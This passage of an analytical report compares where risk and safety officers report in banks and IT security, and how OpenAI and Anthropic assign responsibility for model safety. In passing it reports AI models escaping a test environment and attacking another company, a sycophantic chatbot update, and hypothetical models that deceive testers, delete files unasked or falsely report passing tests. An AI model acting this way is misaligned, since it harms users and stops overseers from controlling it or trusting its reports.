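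Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from company filings whom each CRO reported to, so they could not test the reporting line separately. Their result applies to the whole package as banks adopted it. They suggest that some banks may have treated the requirement as a nuisance, while others may have felt safer with a CRO and taken more risk. The study could also have missed a modest benefit because so few banks were near the threshold.

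Other research is mixed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Hines and Peters, who concluded that risk committees set up voluntarily by financial institutions between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. They also cite Ellul and Yerramilli, who found less risk at banks with strong and independent risk functions, though their measure of strength and independence covered much more than the reporting line. Both findings can hold if having a CRO achieves little unless the CRO has the standing to influence decisions.

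Two international studies of the crisis, both cited by Aebi and colleagues, offer less direct evidence because they examined boards and shareholders rather than the CRO's reporting line. Beltratti and Stulz studied 164 banks and found that those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. Erkens, Hung and Matos studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found the same for firms with more independent boards. Such boards may have pushed managers to take risks that looked profitable at the time. A CRO who reports to the board may therefore be warning people who want the risk as much as the chief executive does.

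### Whom security chiefs report to

Most CISOs still report to an IT executive. In a survey of 662 CISOs (MSSP Alert) by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, 64 per cent did so (Hunt Scanlon, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*). Only 11 per cent reported to the chief executive, and about 5 per cent each to the CFO, the CRO and the legal counsel (CSO Online, 2026).

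Other surveys give very different figures. Kell (2024), in *Why CISOs should report to the CEO—and not the CIO*, cites an investment firm's interviews with 50 security executives, a fifth of whom reported to the chief executive. In a survey by the software company Splunk, the share was 34 per cent in financial services and 84 per cent in healthcare. Karanja and Rosso counted only appointments announced in press releases. Companies may be more likely to announce a CISO who will report directly to the chief executive, which would make that reporting line look more common than it is.

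| Source | Who was in the sample | Report to the chief executive | Report to IT executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karanja and Rosso | 55 CISO appointments announced in 2010–2014 | 49% | 29% (CIO only) |
| Kell | 50 security executives | About 20% | 25% to the CIO, about 16% to the chief technology officer |
| CSO Online | CISOs in the 2026 IANS and Artico survey | 11% | 64% |

The reporting line also varies with rank and company size. In the 2026 survey, 36 per cent of all CISOs reported outside IT, compared with 44 per cent of those with executive titles at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) found that 35 per cent of executive-level CISOs at smaller companies reported to the chief executive, compared with 12 per cent at larger ones. Differences between CISOs who report to the chief executive and those who report to the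 CIO may therefore partly reflect company size.

A single answer about reporting lines also leaves out the dotted lines that some CISOs have. A dotted line is a duty to keep someone informed who is not the CISO's formal manager. According to the 2026 survey report, dotted lines often mattered as much as direct ones, or more. A CISO who reports to the CIO but has a dotted line to the audit committee may therefore be better placed than the survey figures suggest.

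### The claim that losses are 46 per cent higher under the CIO

According to an often-repeated statistic, companies lose 46 per cent more money to security incidents when the CISO reports to the CIO. The figure appears in CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014), a column written after the retailer Target announced that its new CISO would report to the CIO. Two security commentators had argued in a newsletter that this would make the CISO less effective. A third, John Pescatore, replied that there was "zero real-world correlation" between this reporting line and better or worse security.

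The columnist answered Pescatore with results from the 2014 Global State of Information Security Survey, which the accounting firm PwC ran with the magazines CSO and CIO. The survey had more than 9,000 respondents. Organisations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 46 per cent higher financial losses and 14 per cent more downtime than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. Reporting to almost any other senior figure, such as the CFO, was also associated with lower losses than reporting to the CIO. The columnist found the same basic pattern in the 2013 survey.

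The figures contradict Pescatore's claim that there was no correlation, but they do not show that the reporting line caused the difference. Smaller companies usually have less money to lose in an incident, so company size could explain part of the gap if their CISOs were more likely to report to the chief executive in 2014, as they were in the 2025 figures from IANS. The column mentions no adjustment for size.

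Survey respondents also may not know how much they lost. A company with weak security may miss an intrusion and report no loss, while one with good monitoring finds more incidents and reports more damage. This could make the gap look bigger or smaller than it was. A few very expensive incidents can also dominate an average. Having thousands of respondents makes a chance result less likely, but it does not correct errors that many of them share.

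A survey of this kind can show which arrangements are common among the companies that respond and suggest patterns to study, but it cannot isolate the effect of a reporting line.

Academic research has mostly studied reporting lines indirectly. Karanja and Rosso cite Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, who found in 2013 that companies with an IT executive in top management were less likely to suffer breaches. This finding could even support keeping security under the CIO, since a CISO whose boss is in top management is only one step below it.

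Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, compared companies whose CISOs reported inside and outside IT, but used company finances as the outcome. Companies that paid more attention to security tended to have lower operating income, and this relationship was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. That is a point in favour of separating the CISO from IT, though a company can protect its income without preventing breaches.

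### Why companies promote their security chiefs

Gao's work also shows how selection effects can distort such comparisons. In another of the essays, Gao tracks 1,592 large, medium-sized and small American companies from 2008 to 2020 to see when a CISO joins top management, defined as a post at vice-president level or above. A CISO was more likely to join when other companies in the same industry had suffered data breaches, and somewhat more likely when those companies had CISOs in top management themselves, although the evidence for such imitation was weaker.

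The breach estimate implies that if the share of companies breached in an industry rises by 10 percentage points, the chance that a company in that industry has a CISO in top management rises by about 3.4 percentage points. That is a substantial increase relative to the average of 8 per cent.

Gao suggests that companies in one industry use similar systems, so they take an attack on one as a warning to the rest. Investors may also expect a visible response. Companies react to their own breaches too. Karanja and Rosso describe how Heartland Payment Systems, a card-payment company, hired a chief security officer from outside after its 2009 breach and made the officer part of top management.

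The problem that Target and Neiman Marcus pose for researchers can therefore affect a whole industry. If attackers focus on hospitals, some hospitals suffer breaches and others respond by promoting their CISOs. Hospitals then have higher-ranking CISOs and more breaches than furniture makers, even if the promotions prevented many breaches.

The bias can also run the other way. A company that promotes its CISO after a competitor's breach will probably also buy better monitoring and replace old systems, and researchers may credit the CISO's new position with improvements that came from the spending. The same problem would arise if an AI developer moved its head of safety closer to the chief executive after an embarrassing incident, since it would almost certainly change its tests at the same time.

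### What separation costs

Moving an officer out of the department they check has practical drawbacks. IANS notes that IT departments are used to running large budgets and have staff to manage projects. A CISO who moves under the chief executive or the head of legal affairs may have to rebuild that support. IANS also recommends that the CISO and the CIO settle budget trade-offs directly with each other, which is harder when they work for different bosses.

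Separation can also prevent people from seeing a risk as a whole. The Swiss bank UBS, which had written down $37.5 billion on subprime-related holdings when Davies wrote, had kept its market-risk and credit-risk units apart. It later said this had made it harder to see related risks as one portfolio, and it responded by merging the units. Deutsche Bank, which had limited subprime holdings, combined its risk units while keeping them independent of the business up to the top board, according to its chief risk officer, Hugo Banziger. Banziger had an interest in praising this arrangement, but it suggests that risk staff can be independent of the business without being isolated from each other.

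The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, illustrates a gap between the people who set security rules and those who must carry them out. Intruders stole the personal details of about 148 million people. *The Equifax Data Breach*, a December 2018 report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, found that the chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer, while the chief information officer (CIO) reported to the chief executive. Equifax had moved security out of IT after a previous security chief fell out with the CIO of the time.

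On paper, this solved the problem Karanja and Rosso describe, because the CIO could not appraise the security chief or edit the chief's reports. It also meant the security department wrote the rules for systems that IT ran.

In March 2017 the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used web software package. Equifax's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people and told those responsible to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on an old system that consumers used to dispute errors in their credit records, and the company's scans missed the flaw there. Intruders got in through that system in May and remained for 76 days. A device meant to inspect the system's traffic had not been working properly because a digital certificate had expired 19 months earlier. Equifax discovered the intrusion in July, after its staff replaced the certificate.

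The investigators concluded that splitting security from IT at Equifax had left a gap in accountability and that the two departments coordinated poorly. Security staff could show that they had sent the warning, but nobody made sure IT acted on it everywhere. The company later appointed a new CISO who reports to the chief executive.

The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, and the reporting line was only one of several causes. Equifax also ran outdated systems and lacked a complete list of the software it used. A CISO under the CIO might have missed the same flaw. The case shows how a warning can get lost between two departments, but it doesn't establish how much the reporting structure contributed.

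An officer for model behaviour outside the research department would depend on researchers in much the same way. If the officer learns that a test environment may have an open internet connection, researchers or engineers still have to close it. Someone has to know of every environment in use, and a named person has to confirm that each connection is closed before the next test begins. The officer also needs enough contact with researchers to hear about a new environment before anyone runs a model in it.

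## Where AI developers put their safety teams

A developer can keep safety staff in contact with researchers by putting them in the research department. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it placed its safety teams under a vice-president who also leads research. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together whether the company's risk assessments are good enough. Most other large developers have published more about their procedures for approving a model than about who is responsible for the result.

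### OpenAI's reorganisations

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike wrote at the time that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That October the AGI Readiness team (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks) closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment's successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

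All three teams closed around the time their leaders left or changed jobs, which suggests that the teams depended heavily on those individuals. The work may have continued, since researchers can take a project to another team, but a subject without its own team has no leader whose job is to argue for it.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reportedly moved safety under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security under Greg Brockman, the president. A model that breaks out of a test environment concerns both departments, and the first manager they share may be the chief executive, Sam Altman.

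In July Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His work had covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* adds that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, whom it had hired earlier in the year to deal with severe risks. Neither article names Glaese's manager, who is most likely Chen.

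In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

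OpenAI disputed the report the next day, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, who had published without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as the head of safety.

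In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, but it matters more whether somebody combines their findings. A model that is good at finding software flaws may be much more dangerous if it can also work for days without supervision, and a cyber specialist and a self-improvement specialist might each notice only one of these abilities. UBS had this problem when it kept its market-risk and credit-risk units separate. According to OpenAI, Jain is in a position to combine the findings, but its statement does not establish how many staff Jain has for this work.

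Jain's place in the hierarchy also matters. If the July and August accounts are both right, a finding about biological risk goes from the subject lead to Jain and then to Glaese, and probably also through Chen, before it reaches Altman. Nordea's chief risk officer (CRO) thought that about this much distance would weaken an officer's case. Such findings can also go through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

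Turnover makes any of these arrangements harder to run. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year, and that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July. Credit Suisse also lost experienced staff before the Archegos default, but no comparable investigation has linked OpenAI's departures to a missed risk.

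### Responsibility in OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its section on responsibility is less than a page long and deals mainly with legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees large-scale risks for EU purposes.

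This is useful to a regulator, who has to know which company to fine, but the section doesn't tell an engineer with a worrying test result who can act on it. For more detail on deployment decisions, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, an older OpenAI policy on severe risks.

In that older policy, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership" then decides, and can also decide without the group (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A committee of the board can reverse the decision. Because the company's leaders decide as a group, it is harder to identify a single risk owner.

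The Frontier Governance Framework lists individual officers among those who may propose changes to it, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer (CISO), the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process. Being able to propose changes to the framework does not necessarily give an officer any say over a particular model.

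The framework is only the public summary of a fuller document required by the European code, so it may also leave out names that OpenAI has given to regulators. The code bars the executive who monitors risks from running research, so Glaese, who leads both research and safety, does not seem to qualify. OpenAI would need somebody else, perhaps the chief compliance officer, and that person would need enough technical support to question what the research department reports.

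The framework covers risks of severe harm, on much the same scale as California's law, so much everyday model behaviour falls outside it. It does cover harmful manipulation, but mainly organised campaigns to influence the public, and OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory. The 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would probably not have qualified, so the framework does little to identify who is responsible for that kind of failure.

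### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying out its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on 2 December.

The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy, makes sure the work has sufficient resources, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken its own rules.

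The RSO's largest decisions concern the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months:

1. Specialists inside the company assess the risks of its models and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO read the report and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead.
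4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

The board and the trust receive the internal feedback as well as the decision, so they can learn that a specialist disagreed, but only if the specialist wrote the objection down. The directors usually see it after the chief executive and the RSO have decided.

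The procedure does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. Because both must approve the same document, Anthropic's two decision-makers are less likely to leave the matter to each other than Credit Suisse's joint heads were. But if a decision turns out badly, each can still shift responsibility by pointing out that the other approved it too.

Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, describes Kaplan only as co-founder and chief science officer, which does not settle whether he was still the Responsible Scaling Officer.

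As chief science officer, Kaplan can understand the evidence without relying on somebody else's summary, and as a co-founder he is unlikely to be left out of important meetings. But in Schuett's scheme the chief scientific officer owns the risks of research, so the roles of builder and checker overlap when the same person also approves the risk assessment. A bank would have a similar overlap if its head of lending were also its chief risk officer, although Kaplan's title alone does not establish how much of Anthropic's research he manages day to day. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from an earlier version of the policy whether the RSO was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. The current version gives the RSO a share in the final decision, which puts the post closer to owning risk than to providing independent challenge.

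The policy's governance section does not specify who the RSO reports to, or who can appraise or dismiss the RSO. Presumably it is the chief executive. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's conduct must reach a board member.

A founder can also probably disagree with the chief executive more openly than a hired CRO can. When Anthropic lists its shares, a company belonging to its seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, though the trust will choose most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a founder may find it harder to be detached about the company's success. An RSO hired from outside would not have that attachment, but would lack the protection a founder has when disagreeing with the chief executive.

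Like OpenAI's framework, the policy is about catastrophes. It covers models that might sabotage the work of people who depend on them, but Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. If a Claude model falsely told a customer that the customer's software had passed its tests, that alone would not be a matter for the RSO.

### How the published policies compare

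Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One of the four groups of criteria, risk governance, covers who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and what it tells outsiders.

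The median score for risk governance was 20 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 49 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 7 per cent. The table gives the results for six large developers. An executive risk officer is a senior person dedicated to overseeing risk, much like a bank's chief risk officer.

| Developer | Role or body in its framework | Risk governance score | Executive risk officer score |
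|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, company leadership | 35% | 0% |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer, designated senior executives | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | Few details on who owns risks | 16% | 0% |
| Meta | A leadership team | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | 12% | 0% |

Microsoft scored highest of the twelve on naming risk owners, at 75 per cent, because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define the officer's duties. Google DeepMind's phrase about governance bodies could refer to almost any committee at the company or its parent, Google.

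Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether a model can go ahead. Far fewer identified who owned the risk, and eight companies' frameworks included no executive risk officer. A company can therefore describe its release process fairly well without making clear to outsiders who would be accountable for a bad release.

The scores measure what companies put in writing, not how they organise their safety staff. A low score does not mean that Meta or xAI lacks a head of safety, or a clear reporting line for that person. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. They also point out that smaller developers may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38 per cent, ahead of OpenAI. The assessment predates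 OpenAI's May 2026 framework and the current version of Anthropic's policy.

The scores are also hard to use as evidence about structure, because the criteria reward companies for having the same posts and committees as banks and other hazardous industries. A company with an executive risk officer scores higher whether or not the officer makes its models safer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no benefit when US law forced banks to appoint a chief risk officer, so a developer could raise its score by copying a bank without reducing its risks.

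The results are more useful for judging what is feasible. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent. For analysing and evaluating risks, it would score only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow mature governance practices from older industries, but that good methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. Naming a risk owner is among the easier things a developer could do, since it requires no scientific advance.

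### The case for putting safety inside research

Chen defended OpenAI's July merger by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate safety department may see a model for the first time when it is nearly finished. By then the company has spent most of the money, told customers to expect a release and lost the chance to change how it trained the model. A safety researcher who sits with the training team can object while a change still takes only an afternoon.

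The Claude incidents of 2026 support this argument because they happened during tests. So does the Equifax breach, in which IT failed to act fully on a warning from a separate security department. Goldman Sachs, whose traders and risk managers talked constantly, avoided the worst subprime losses, but these are individual cases.

Safety staff can have early access without reporting to the same manager as the researchers. A developer could give an outside officer the right to see every training plan and attend the meetings where researchers discuss it. However, researchers might tell a colleague more than they tell an inspector, and the right to attend a meeting is of little use if they settle everything informally beforehand.

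Expertise is a better reason to integrate safety and research teams. Few people can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, and many of them want to do research. If a developer moves them to a compliance department, some may leave, and those who stay may lose touch with how the newest models work. Schuett would also keep safety researchers with the people who build models, but would have others do the checking. OpenAI's merger fits the first half of that advice, and the Safety Advisory Group might provide the second if enough of its members work outside research.

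The effect on speed is harder to assess. A vice-president in charge of both research and safety can settle a disagreement the same day, while two separate departments may have to wait for the chief executive. The research on banks and security did not measure how long such decisions took or whether faster ones were better. A fast process can still produce a bad first decision, as when OpenAI quickly released its flattering model in April 2025 and soon had to withdraw it.

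### The case against a shared boss

Suppose a vice-president has promised a new model by the end of the month. A safety lead finds that the model sometimes deletes a user's files without asking and wants two weeks to fix it. The vice-president knows about both the deadline and the danger, and may well make the right choice. But if the vice-president releases the model on time, nobody higher up has to learn that the safety lead objected. The safety lead could go over the vice-president's head, but that could hurt the safety lead's next appraisal.

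The Next Web describes critics who argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. The nearest comparison is in security, where a CISO who reports to the chief information officer also works for the person whose systems the CISO checks. The evidence from security is weak, because the often-repeated 46 per cent difference in losses may partly reflect company size.

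Bank studies provide even less direct evidence. Neither of the reporting lines that Aebi and colleagues studied resembles that of a safety team inside research. The closest equivalent would be a chief risk officer who reported to the head of trading, which the Federal Reserve's rule rules out at large US banks. Regulators evidently considered the conflict of interest serious, but because nearly every bank follows the rule, researchers have few exceptions to compare.

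OpenAI's history also weakens the critics' case. Superalignment had its own leaders and a promised share of computing power, and Leike still left complaining that products came first. A separate team can lose arguments, and executives can close it. The 2026 merger won't clearly show whether integration works, either. OpenAI reorganised its safety work in the same period as the attack on Hugging Face, so if its models cause fewer incidents in 2027, better test environments might be the reason.

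The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about the research department having the last word on safety researchers' objections than about those researchers working there. It does not establish that they should leave the department. A large developer can keep most of its safety researchers close to the models and employ a smaller group outside the department to judge their findings.

Placing some safety staff outside research is hard for a small developer, which may have only two or three people able to judge whether a model is deceptive. It could leave them all in research and adopt a simpler rule that if a research manager overrules a safety objection, the chief executive receives the objection before the release, in the objector's own words.

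## Rank, pay and budget

A risk officer's objection can reach senior managers without changing their decision. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) reports that David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to warn its senior managers about subprime loans but could not restrain them. Whether managers listen may depend on how the officer's rank and pay compare with those of the people who want to go ahead. The officer also needs money, staff and computing power to gather evidence for an objection.

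### Measuring a risk officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether banks took less risk when their risk officers had more standing. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Using company filings from 1994 to 2009, they scored each bank every year on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer (CRO), or someone in an equivalent job
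- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

The researchers combined the six measures into one risk management index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weights that let a single score capture as much of the variation among banks as possible. They therefore did not have to decide themselves how much pay should count relative to, say, committee meetings.

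By 2006, 96 per cent of the banks had a CRO, up from 40 per cent in 1994, so differences in the index just before the financial crisis came mostly from the officer's rank and pay and the board's oversight. Aebi and colleagues reported that the vast majority of banks had no CRO at that time, but Ellul and Yerramilli studied larger banks and also counted as CROs the chief credit, lending and compliance officers who oversaw risk across the company.

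Citigroup, the largest bank in the sample, scored 0.48 before the crisis, against an average of about 0.67. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 and Wells Fargo 1.27. Wachovia had an above-average score of 0.83 but still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

Pay is the least reliable part of the index. Banks had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in about a fifth of the yearly observations. For other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli took the figure for the fifth-best-paid executive and subtracted one percentage point, which probably overstates what many of them earned. They argue that this error would make a link between standing and risk harder to find.

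### What the index predicted

The study's main measure of risk is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7 per cent. Banks that scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on the index had 5.4 per cent less tail risk the following year, after adjustments for size, profits, capital and other characteristics. That would reduce a 4.7 per cent fall to about 4.4 per cent. When the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2 per cent, which would bring the fall down to about 4.1 per cent.

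Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better share returns and less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these results, which rest on simple comparisons between banks. High-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but the difference largely disappeared after a better adjustment for bank size. The index had no significant link to the amount of derivatives that banks traded in the crisis.

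Outside the crisis years, shareholders in high-scoring banks earned no better returns than shareholders in other banks. Investors would therefore probably have complained little if a bank weakened its risk function in a good year.

### Whether standing reduced the risk

Selection effects could distort these results in either direction. A cautious bank might have both safer loans and a stronger risk function, which would exaggerate the benefit of the risk function. A bank that plans to take more risk might strengthen its risk function first, which would hide some of that benefit.

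To see which pattern was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most did not strengthen their risk functions the most, as would be expected if banks matched those functions to their risks. Their risk functions also continued to score lower than other banks' in the following years. This suggests that some banks have a lasting culture of caution and others a lasting appetite for risk, and that this culture shapes both their lending and their risk functions.

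Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the influence of any culture that stays the same, and the link between the index and tail risk remained in that comparison. A change in culture could still explain the link, for example if a new board cut lending and promoted the CRO in the same year.

The researchers therefore used other banks' scores to isolate changes in a bank's score that were unrelated to its own appetite for risk. Scores rose across the industry between 1998 and 2000, and for each bank they calculated the average rise among other banks of similar size. This average predicted the bank's own later score but should not have affected its later losses in any other way. Banks that scored higher for this reason again had less tail risk, both in the crisis and from 2001 to 2010.

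These results are less certain than the simpler ones. If the index had no effect, chance would still produce a result this strong almost one time in ten. Banks of similar size also have other things in common. Congress lifted some restrictions on banks' activities in 1999, and if large banks entered new businesses while strengthening their risk functions, the method might not separate the two effects. A further test, which allowed for each bank's earlier risk, found an effect in the same direction, but the estimate was more than four times as large as the one from comparing each bank with itself. The size of any benefit is therefore very uncertain. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole link.

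### Why a pay rise may not be enough

Paying a risk officer more may not reduce risk by itself. Ellul and Yerramilli tested the CRO's relative pay and the board's oversight separately, and found no significant link between either one and tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. During the crisis, higher CRO pay was associated mainly with higher profits, while fewer bad loans and less tail risk were associated mainly with better board oversight. High pay may be a sign that a company already listens to its risk officer. If so, a raise for an officer whom everyone ignores would change little.

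The form of pay matters as well. Ellul and Yerramilli left out shares and options because a CRO whose income depends heavily on performance may have less reason to restrain the traders. A safety officer at an AI developer about to list its shares faces the same conflict. A large grant of shares would put the officer among the best-paid executives but also give them a reason not to delay a release.

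*Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) provides separate evidence on risk managers, from subprime mortgages that lenders sold to investors. Once a lender has sold a loan, the investor bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so the lender has less reason to check the borrower carefully, a problem economists call moral hazard.

The study used a rule of thumb in the mortgage market, under which investors were more willing to buy loans with little documentation if the borrower had a credit score of 620 or more. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues explain why this is a useful test in a later review of mortgage financing. A borrower who scored 621 was hardly different from one who scored 619, but lenders could sell the first borrower's loan more easily and more than a month sooner. Loans just above the cut-off defaulted more often than those just below it,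 which suggests that lenders had checked those borrowers less carefully.

Keys, Mukherjee and their co-authors found that stronger risk departments partly reduced this problem. Ellul and Yerramilli report that the study measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the five best-paid executives' total pay, and that lenders with more powerful risk managers had lower default rates. But elsewhere they describe it as a measure of the chief financial officer's power, so the person measured may not always have been a dedicated risk manager.

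The cut-off at 620 isolates the effect of being able to sell a loan easily, but not the effect of the risk manager's pay, because lenders set that pay themselves. The study also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, so outside supervision evidently did not remove the need for care inside the company.

An AI product team has a similar incentive problem when it can meet its deadline by releasing a faulty model and leave users or another department to deal with the harm.

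### Paying for security from the IT budget

Suppose a chief information security officer (CISO) reports to the chief information officer (CIO), who pays for security out of the IT budget. The CISO asks for $2 million to test a new customer database before it goes live. The CIO has promised the database by spring and could spend that money on finishing it. If the CIO refuses, nothing visible happens. If intruders later steal the customers' records, the legal department handles the lawsuits, the sales department loses customers, and the IT budget covers only the repairs.

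The CISO in this example lacks budget authority, which is the right to allocate money, staff or computing power without the consent of the department the CISO checks. The CIO may not need to refuse requests often, because a CISO who expects a refusal will probably ask for less.

A model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 shows how much this can matter. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it for managers. A company has data that it would lose L dollars by failing to protect, and v is the probability of a breach if it spends nothing more on security. Its expected loss is v times L. If the company spends z dollars, the probability falls to S, and the net benefit is:

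(v − S) × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so the company reaches this point well before it has eliminated the risk. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas for how the probability of a breach falls as spending rises. In both, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37 per cent (1/e) of the expected loss.

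A company with a 20 per cent chance of losing $50 million has an expected loss of $10 million, so it should spend at most about $3.7 million. If the CIO's budget would bear only 30 per cent of any loss, its expected loss is $3 million, and the CIO should want to spend at most about $1.1 million. The CIO assesses the risk correctly but counts only the part of the loss that the IT department would pay.

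Actual spending can fall even further than the ceiling does. In one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, with suitable numbers, the probability of a breach is v ÷ (1 + 0.4z), where v is the probability with no spending and z is spending in millions of dollars, so spending $2.5 million halves the risk. The table compares the level of spending that is best for the company with the level that is best for the CIO's budget.

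| | Whole company | CIO's budget, bearing 30% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss that the decision-maker counts | $10 million | $3 million |
| Ceiling on spending | $3.7 million | $1.1 million |
| Best spending in this example | $2.5 million | $0.24 million |
| Expected loss left for the whole company | $5 million | $9.1 million |

The CIO ignores 70 per cent of the loss and cuts security spending by 90 per cent. The company's total expected cost, including that spending, rises from $7.5 million to about $9.4 million. The cut would be smaller if security measures worked better. If each dollar bought 25 times as much protection, the CIO would spend about half of what was best for the company.

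A company can correct this by giving the decision to somebody who answers for the company's whole loss, such as the chief executive. But the chief executive may also count only part of the harm. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that adds the losses a breach causes to other people and organisations. If the breach in the example also had an expected cost to customers of $40 million, the ceiling for society would be about $18 million, five times the company's own. Most of the harm also falls outside the company when a chatbot flatters its users into bad decisions, so moving the safety budget to the chief executive solves only part of the problem.

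### Limits of the model

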